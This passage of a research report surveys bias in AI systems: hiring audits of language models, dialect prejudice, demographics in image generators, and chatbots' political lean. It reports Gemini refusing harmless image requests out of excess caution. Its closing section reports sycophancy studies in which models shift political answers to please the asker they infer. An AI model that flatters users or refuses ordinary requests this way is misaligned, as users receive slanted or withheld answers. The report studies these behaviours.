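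The edit also requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could apply it to four open models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, so an employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to make the edit. It addresses only disparate treatment. If a model gives too much weight to an unbroken work history and one group has more career breaks, equalising the activations for race would not necessarily remove the disadvantage.

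### Comparing two candidates at once

Employers often have to choose between applicants, which can make a small bias matter more. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model chose the woman more often than the man. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which label each sex received, the difference disappeared.

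The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. If the effects of order and gender add together, the models would pick a man listed first over an equally qualified woman listed second about 57% of the time. An employer could cancel much of the order effect by asking twice and swapping the candidates the second time, but the preference for women would remain.

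When the models instead rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, at 0.09 SD, and not statistically significant in any single model. Two candidates can both get an 8, but a forced choice means rejecting one of them, so even a slight preference can decide the result. Language models wrote Rozado's CVs, which were closely matched, so nearly every choice was close. Names would presumably decide fewer cases in a pool with obvious differences in skill.

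Which group a model favours can also depend on the question it is asked. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. But when it was asked to act as a recruiter and estimate salaries in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), its estimates averaged $899 a year higher for the male version of a résumé. All five models tested in that paper gave men higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

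Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male résumés used descriptions such as "technical lead" and the female ones "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of gender in four models. With identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four when the model was told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it was told to act as a senior expert with fairness training. The hiring and pay results need not conflict, because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and men earn more on average. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and still suggest offering them less.

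### Prejudice against a dialect

Names are an obvious clue to race, and developers know to test for bias based on them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for bias when the prompt doesn't mention race. They adapted the *matched guise* method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. One version of their test used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers measured how likely the model was to describe the author of each text as, for example, intelligent or lazy.

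Hofmann and colleagues tested how 12 language models, including GPT-4, judged text written in African American English. The models associated the dialect with worse traits than Americans had associated with Black people in any comparable survey since 1933. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". The researchers call bias in response to dialect covert, and bias in response to direct questions about race overt. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same results, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the findings.

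The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so these percentages are weak evidence about real sentences, but they show that the association can affect the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they choose.

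Post-training seems to have changed overt bias far more than covert bias. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of overt descriptions rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of covert ones rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. This is probably because raters notice insults to Black people but are rarely asked to compare how a model treats two dialects. Even when race is visible, favourable descriptions do not guarantee equal decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, a version of GPT-3.5 was the only model to favour white names.

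Newer models show the same prejudice, but its strength depends on how the texts are presented. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same tweets and translations for 12 traits. All three rated the African American English versions as less articulate and less sophisticated. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one text at a time, and generally larger when they saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, seeing both increased the differences by about half on average. Training Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits but increased it on others.

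Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But the two tests differ slightly, because a model can learn to describe African Americans favourably as a group without learning to do the same for a text labelled as African American English. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges Hofmann and colleagues more directly. Every model it tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them, so the gap between polite overt answers and covert prejudice is not universal.

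*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested also associated these speakers with negative traits. GPT-5 Mini linked dialect almost perfectly with a lack of education. Again, the bias was larger when the prompt named the dialect. The retests of African American English used only models older than GPT-5 Mini, so it remains uncertain how much of the prejudice against its speakers survives in the latest chatbots.

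Most people write résumés in standard English, which limits how often dialect could affect a first screening. Dialect is more likely to matter when software assesses social media posts, interview transcripts or informal messages. A Black applicant could therefore benefit slightly from their name during résumé screening but be disadvantaged by their dialect at the next stage.

### From test prompts to hiring software

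None of these experiments tested a product that employers buy. Kyra Wilson explained in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) that researchers have to approximate commercial systems because companies keep them private. A product may use an embedding model to narrow the list of applicants and a chatbot to rate the rest, with a prompt that outsiders never see. Nobody can infer a product's bias just from knowing which model it uses, since adding a company description can by itself create a gap of several points.

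The experiments still show that a vendor cannot rely on an instruction to be fair, anonymous résumés or the model's explanations. They also undermine any general claim that language models favour white applicants, and give some support to Jason Hausenloy's claim that they favour Black and female ones. But his claim is about hiring at scale, and the larger gaps come from invented situations with two sharply defined groups. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening tool would normally have.

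A vendor could determine whether its own product favours some groups by running the complete system, with the customer's real prompt and job advertisement, on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The impact ratios that New York City requires cannot isolate the effect of a name.

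## Whom should an image generator show when asked for a doctor or a soldier?

An image generator, which turns a written request (the prompt) into a picture, has to give a doctor a face, and viewers will read a sex and usually a race into it. A language model that rates résumés, by contrast, can ignore an applicant's name. One picture of a white male doctor can't establish that a generator is biased, so researchers request the same picture many times, sort the people in the results by apparent race and sex, and compare the shares with a benchmark. Much of the argument about image generators is about which benchmark to use.

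Sorting the people in generated images by gender is a weak point. These people don't exist, so they have only a perceived gender, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out. Most researchers leave the sorting to another AI system, which makes its own mistakes.

### Stereotypes beyond the real workforce

In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that two leading generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, made the gender and racial gaps between jobs look wider than they are. In a study of about 150 occupations the same year, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

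Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, put numbers on this for four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. They generated 100 pictures per job with each version and compared them with US labour statistics:

| | Women in the US workforce | Women in the pictures (lowest to highest version) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 3–4% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
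| Teacher | 74% | 17–55% |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |

The first two rows fit the usual description of these models as exaggerating stereotypes. The last two don't, because a model that exaggerated stereotypes would draw hardly any male hair stylists. The older versions seem to have tended strongly to draw men whatever the job. On average, women's share of the pictures was 27 percentage points too low in the first version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest. One author checked the sorting software on only 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48, but gaps this large would remain even if the error rate were much higher.

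### Gemini's Black Nazis

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people. Users soon asked it for historical figures, including German soldiers of 1943 and Vikings. According to Gizmodo (2024), it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. Google turned the feature off on Thursday 22 February and gave an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

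Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

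The episode became the standard example for people who think AI favours minorities, and President Trump's order against "woke AI" cites pictures like these. The episode is good evidence that a company can create one bias while trying to correct another, but weaker evidence of a lasting bias, because Google withdrew the feature within a month.

### How a hidden instruction falsifies history

Many people concluded that Gemini had been secretly adding words to their prompts. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean that or further training. The technique certainly exists, and Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, describe it as common. It works like this:

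1. The user types "German soldiers in 1943".
2. Software between the user and the image model detects a request for people and adds a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups".
3. The image model receives the longer prompt and follows it. The added phrase explicitly asks for several races, while the date only hints at who served in the German army.
4. The user sees the picture but not the added phrase.

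The rule works for football players and fails for the German army because it responds to the presence of people and ignores the setting.

Wan and colleagues measured the damage with 756 groups of people from real historical events, such as the American Founding Fathers. For the racial part of the test, they checked each picture for seven racial groups and scored whether the model had been right to include or leave out each one. DALL-E 3 was right 65% of the time with no added phrase and 56% to 57% with one. It drew about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture on average without the phrase, and 2.0 to 2.2 too many with it. So the phrase made things clearly worse, but the model was already poor at history. (Some of the surplus groups may come from the sorting software, since one misread face in a crowd adds a group that isn't there.)

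The researchers also tried to fix this by having a language model look up on Wikipedia who took part in the event and put those facts into the prompt along with the diversity phrase. Accuracy rose to 69%, higher than with no intervention.

Diversity instructions can also overcorrect in non-historical scenes. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators for people in five jobs, with and without such an instruction. Grok-2's software engineers went from all men and 90% white without the instruction to all women and none white with it. Those drawn by Google's Imagen 4 went from 100% white to 10%. Each figure is based on at most ten pictures, so the exact percentages mean little, but such large swings are hard to explain by chance.

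### What the newest generators draw

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested a Gemini image model and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 with prompts that gave no job, place or date, such as "a person". Of 3,200 pictures, 96% showed someone whom the software classified as white. None of the Gemini model's 1,600 pictures showed a Black or Asian person. Two years earlier, Google had apologised for nearly the opposite problem, when Gemini showed too few white people in some historical pictures.

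Gemini drew women 94% of the time, while GPT Image drew men 71% of the time. Small changes in wording could reverse the result. GPT Image drew a man for 99% of requests for "a human being" but a woman for 73% of requests for "someone". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that wording also affected Midjourney, another popular generator, which drew men for 82% of prompts that named a job and 66% of prompts that described the work instead.

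*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with census data on race. The researchers gave three generators 150 prompts naming a job, a place or a surname, and ran each prompt 100 times. All three generators under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast did worst, drawing 172 Black people in about 15,000 pictures and falling short of the census figure on every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%. Two of the models over-represented White people. The third, a version of Stable Diffusion, under-represented them and drew many more Asian people. The researchers tested cheap, fast versions of the generators, and the software they used to identify race was unreliable for Hispanic people.

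Counting how many people of each group appear also misses *how* a generator draws them. In all three models, Black faces resembled one another more than the faces of other groups did. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) used software to score the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators, with race named in the prompt. White faces scored higher than Black faces in every generator on both main measures. Such software can itself be biased, so the study also scored photographs of real people. The gaps on the two measures were 0.23 and 0.38 SD for the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 SD for the generated faces. The generators therefore seem to add a bias of their own, although the scores match human judgements only moderately well.

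### Four benchmarks for the same pictures

Mucher and colleagues measure the distance between a set of pictures and a benchmark as

distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share in the pictures − share in the benchmark|

The result is the share of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group to match the benchmark. It averaged 0.31 for the two generators closest to the census and 0.45 for the third.

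Take surgeons, 22% of whom are women in the US, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use. Suppose one generator draws 22 women in 100 pictures of surgeons, and another draws 50:

| Benchmark | Women per 100 | Distance with 22 women | Distance with 50 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surgeons today | 22 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Historical record, for surgeons in George Washington's army | about 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
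| User's request, for a female surgeon | 100 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Each generator is perfect by one standard and clearly biased by another, much as COMPAS was with its competing definitions of fairness.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five image generators with German employment statistics and found that overall they did not exaggerate the gender gaps between sectors. For technical jobs, four of the five showed a higher share of women than actually work in them. But all five failed when the researchers scored the same pictures against equal shares. The German comparison is lenient because it uses broad sectors, so a generator could match the average for a sector while getting every job in it wrong.

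"The actual population" is ambiguous. The 48% figure for scientists combines physicists, about 20% of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Gupta and Brown write that none of their models was racially diverse "by any reasonable measure". The software classified 59% of the people pictured as white, close to the non-Hispanic white share of the US population in the 2020 census, which was about 58%. It classified another 9% as Middle Eastern, a group the census counts as white. Compared with the US population, the pictures mainly underrepresented Latinos, who were 6% of the people shown and 19% of the population. Compared with the world's population, the pictures had far too many white people and too few Asians.

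Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. An image generator should follow the request when a user asks for a female surgeon, and the historical record when a user asks for the German army in 1943. Google took the same position after the Gemini episode. But the historical record can be incomplete. *Synthetic History* (2025), which also found implausible mixes of people in generated pictures of the past, had to use a language model's estimates of who would have been there.

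The hard case is a request for "a surgeon" or "a soldier" with no other details. Matching real workforce shares would be accurate, while showing equal numbers of male and female surgeons could give users a false idea of the profession. But accurate pictures can reinforce past exclusion. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the choice to schools and other buyers. The case for equal shares is stronger for talking animals, because there is no real population to misrepresent. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that language models leave out nearly all female animal characters.

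The choice between workforce shares and equal shares matters less for someone who sees a single picture. A generator that matched the US workforce would show a man to 78% of people who asked for one surgeon. If it drew four pictures at a time, 63% of users would see at least one woman (1 − 0.78⁴). Neither standard can justify a generator that draws no Black people in 1,600 attempts at "a person".

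### Can a model tell when groups differ?

Google mistakenly applied a rule about treating groups alike where the facts about them differed. Wang, Phan and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake in text in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They define *difference awareness* as the ability to treat groups differently when that is appropriate. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may legally prefer a Reform Jew to a Presbyterian, while most employers are not allowed to consider religion.

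The test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. The two scores are:

difference awareness = times the model picks the right group ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = times the model picks the right group ÷ (that number + times it singles out a group when it shouldn't)

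A model that picks the right group in 700 of 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly singles one out in 300 of 1,000 where they don't, scores 0.7 on both measures. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness, yet it could get full marks on most older fairness tests. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of these older tests and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike.

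They then tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually reduced its difference awareness. Some models that had correctly identified women as over-represented in an occupation then answered that they were not. Instructions to pay more attention to differences caused the opposite error, as the models began to report differences that didn't exist.

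Half of the questions are about facts and half are about values, and a low score means something different in each half. A model that misstates a country's religious make-up has made an error. But one value question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and the expected answer is yes. Someone who thinks hiring should ignore race would call that answer slanted. Low scores on the factual half are better evidence of a defect, and they reflect a problem closer to the one in the images of 1943 soldiers. The study did not test image generators, and its models are now about two years old.

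### Women who are always younger

Matching reality and treating the sexes equally mostly lead to the same result for age. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, so a generator following either standard would show them at the same average age.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan tested whether stereotypes are accurate. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. People made or chose most of this material, and AI systems are trained on similar material.

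The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. Nature Asia reports that it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. It also gave them less experience, according to Stanford University (2025). When asked to rate the résumés, ChatGPT scored older men higher than women.

A gap of 1.6 years is small, but the correct figure is about zero, and the error is in the same direction as the one in online images. The ratings don't necessarily contradict the hiring audits in which most chatbots slightly favoured women, because those audits gave men and women identical résumés, while here ChatGPT had written weaker ones for the women. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé from a few details could therefore be hurt more by the weaker résumé than she is helped by having a woman's name when it is screened.

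## Do chatbots lean left, and how much of the lean comes from the test?

Researchers can check AI-generated pictures of surgeons against labour statistics, but to measure a chatbot's slant they have to choose a midpoint, such as the zero on a questionnaire, the halfway point between two parties, or whatever readers consider neutral. By most of these standards, chatbots that know nothing about the user lean left. How far they lean varies widely, partly because of how researchers ask the questions.

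### Political questionnaires

The simplest way to measure a language model's political lean is to give it a political quiz made for people. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three such quizzes, ten times each. The best known is the Political Compass, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. About 96% of the models landed in the libertarian left quarter, and none landed on the economic right.

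The models' scores barely changed from one attempt to the next. About 90% or more of the variation in scores came from differences between models, and the rest from chance. But each attempt used the same prompt, so this doesn't show that a model would score the same on differently worded questions.

The Political Compass's social axis is meant to capture attitudes to authority, but the models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.05) with their authority scores on another of the quizzes. Their scores had a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.64) with that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism. A "libertarian" score on the Political Compass therefore mostly means that a model gave socially progressive answers.

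Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the statements by hand and found another fault. Agreeing counts as right-wing for 36 of the 62 statements and as left-wing for only 20. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), someone who mildly agreed with everything would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62, or about +0.26. People and language models both tend to agree with survey statements, so this fault should push scores to the right. The six models in the study still scored between −1.23 and −0.42.

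A model's score on a political quiz poorly predicts how it handles other political work. Sakhawat and colleagues also had the models rate the slant of about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale and compared the ratings with those of media monitors. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points too far left. They correctly identified 19% of far-left articles and only 2% of far-right ones. A left-wing person would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and see neutral articles as right-wing. A model's economic score on the quizzes also had practically no relation to its errors on economic news.

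### Closer to Democrats or to Republicans?

Comparing a model's answers with those of real voters avoids relying on a quiz-maker's idea of the centre. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with questions from American opinion surveys. The method measures how far a model's answer is from the answers of each party's supporters. Here is an invented question about whether people support a policy:

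| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Suppose the model answers "somewhat support". Its distance from a group of voters is the average number of steps they would have to move to give the same answer, divided by three, the longest possible move. Among Democrats, 65% would have to move one step and 5% two steps, which averages 0.75 steps and gives a distance of 0.25. Among Republicans, 40% would have to move one step and another 40% two steps, which averages 1.2 steps and gives a distance of 0.40. The model's answer is closer to the Democrats. Statisticians call this measure the *Wasserstein distance*.

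Törnberg and Schimmel applied it to 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys from 2017 to 2021. The six models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, where an even split would be 50%. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%.

These percentages show how often a model's answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but not how much closer. When the two parties' supporters give nearly the same answers, a tiny difference determines which party the model is counted as closer to. This probably explains why the lean looks so much weaker across all 1,540 questions. Voters' views have also changed since 2021, so a comparison with today's Democrats and Republicans might give different results.

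### Votes in three parliaments

The United States is an unusual place to look for the political centre, since positions that count as left-wing there can be mainstream elsewhere. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared language models with parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They did it as follows:

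1. They collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish proposals on which the parties had voted. From each one they kept only the part that called for action, because the rest often argues for it.
2. They told each model to vote for or against every proposal. For Spain, the model could also abstain.
3. They used the parties' votes to build a formula that predicts where political scientists place each party on an economic scale and a cultural scale.
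4. They put the models' votes through the same formula, which gave each model a position among the parties.

In Norway the models were near the Labour Party, the Greens and the two parties to Labour's left. In Spain they were closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, and well away from the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox. Chen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as centre-left. That description fits the Netherlands less well. The models scored close to the middle there, at roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one, both of which run from 0 to 10.

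The study suggests the lean isn't limited to American questions, but it tested small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Forcing a model to vote also has the same weakness as an agree-or-disagree quiz, because a model that tends to say yes will resemble whichever parties vote for the most proposals.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict how members of the European Parliament voted. Their predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups, which the paper treats as a left-centrist bias. But predicting someone's vote isn't the same as agreeing with it, and the models predicted the far right better than the far left.

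### Slant as readers see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgements. On average, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

According to Harrison, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' judgements are more persuasive, because people usually notice a slant against their own side more easily than one in its favour.

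Readers saw a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant, even though Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. If one instruction can reduce the slant readers see, at least part of that slant comes from how a model presents an issue by default, which a company can easily change.

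### Thirty words or fewer

In June 2026 Schaul put the researchers' questions to six newer models for The Washington Post. He told the models to write at most 30 words, at a level suited to 14- or 15-year-olds. He then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

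| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even Grok gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Gemini nearly always presented both sides, even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Schaul asked every question five times, and the share of each kind of answer stayed fairly stable.

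OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more space for context. That is a serious objection, since 30 words leave room for little more than one argument. A critic who repeated the test on two of the models found that the result depended heavily on the instructions:

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
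|---|---|---|
| Schaul's result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also leaving out fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

In the last row, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rightly excludes the question about conquest, since most Republicans don't want to conquer other countries either. But a tester who can choose which questions count as disputed has a lot of influence over the result.

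Some lean remained under these conditions. The critic had two AI models score the remaining answers more finely, and they found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. Only about a tenth of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing. The word limit seems to turn a mild preference into a one-sided answer, much as forcing models to choose between two CVs magnified their slight preference for women.

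The reader ratings may have some of the same problem. Schaul notes that Westwood and his colleagues gave the models the same instructions but more room to answer.

### Writing tasks in Sweden

People also ask chatbots to write for them, and the text could be slanted even when nobody asks for the model's opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested this before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study combined 107 political proposals, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption. Each prompt had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea, and a version that called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts.

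Another language model rated each text on a five-step scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. Averaging the ratings gave every model a position on each proposal between −2 and +2. For 97 of the proposals, the researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, taken from voter-guide websites. These are the average distances between some of the models and parties, with the parties in order from left to right:

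| | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, some only slightly, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as good news about every model except Grok.

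The distances are weaker evidence of moderation than the headline suggests. On each proposal, a party's position is 1 or 2 points from zero. A chatbot that wrote perfectly balanced texts on every proposal would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and so is every model in the table. The distances show that none of the models closely resembles a party, but a balanced model could have similar distances to one that takes left-wing positions on some issues and right-wing positions on others. A comparison of 43 language models with American legislators, judges and voters found the second pattern, with strongly partisan positions on particular topics offsetting each other.

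The models also tended to support whatever proposal the prompt mentioned. With neutral prompts, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. But the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites an argument in favour. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 for a progressive proposal, introducing a third legal gender, and +0.79 for a conservative one, repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so they can hardly have been following a consistent ideology.

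Grok did lean the same way on both proposals, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal. It was also much more supportive than the others of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22 compared with −0.03). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Musk's stated wish for Grok to share his views. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. These results put Grok to the right of its rivals on some issues, but it still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in Schaul's test.

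GPT's results show how much the task matters. Its Swedish texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model's, but GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in Schaul's test. The two tests used different languages, topics and model versions, and the Swedish prompts allowed longer answers, of several hundred words. Bruinsma and colleagues released their draft before human coders had finished checking the ratings.

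### Who does the model think is asking?

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear. Training can reinforce this tendency because companies try to make chatbots agreeable and human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that tests of political slant partly measure sycophancy, because even a bare multiple-choice question gives the model a hint about who is asking.

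To find out, they took the 500 survey questions with the largest gaps between the parties and changed only the introduction. In one version it read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". In another the asker was a progressive Democrat. They ran this experiment in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1:

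| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher who studies AI | Within 5 points of the model's default |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By default, all six models leaned left. When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed from the left half to the right half, and GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half.

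A progressive asker made much less difference. The share rose by 10 to 17 points, and on the distance measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to describe the person asking a question that came without an introduction. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. For the 30 most partisan questions, the models also guessed which answer the asker wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker had no introduction, 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican.

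Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit a researcher they assume is liberal. This could have affected Sakhawat and colleagues' quiz results, because their prompt said the quiz was for academic research.

### Room to move

A *ceiling effect* is a simpler explanation for why the models moved so much further right than left. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can move only 25 points further left, but 75 points right. At the midpoints of the table's ranges, the models moved over half of the available distance for the progressive asker and about 60% of it for the conservative, so by this measure they accommodated both to a similar degree.

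Törnberg and Schimmel discuss this explanation, and one of their findings supports it. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for the progressive. As they argue, this pattern counts against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users, although six models are very few for a correlation. But a model with a left-leaning default of its own and an equal willingness to please anyone would produce the same pattern. The eightfold difference therefore can't show that the default lean is itself an attempt to please a liberal researcher.

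The models' guesses about what the asker wants to hear are more direct evidence. But a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also guess that the asker wants to hear it, so the guesses could be a result of the lean rather than its cause.

Törnberg and Schimmel ran a better test, on a small scale, by replacing the imagined researcher with someone else. They told the models that the asker was a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. The answers hardly changed for the student. For the other two, they moved right by 0.03 to 0.04 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the default lean came mostly from deference to a liberal academic, the retiree should have received far more conservative answers.

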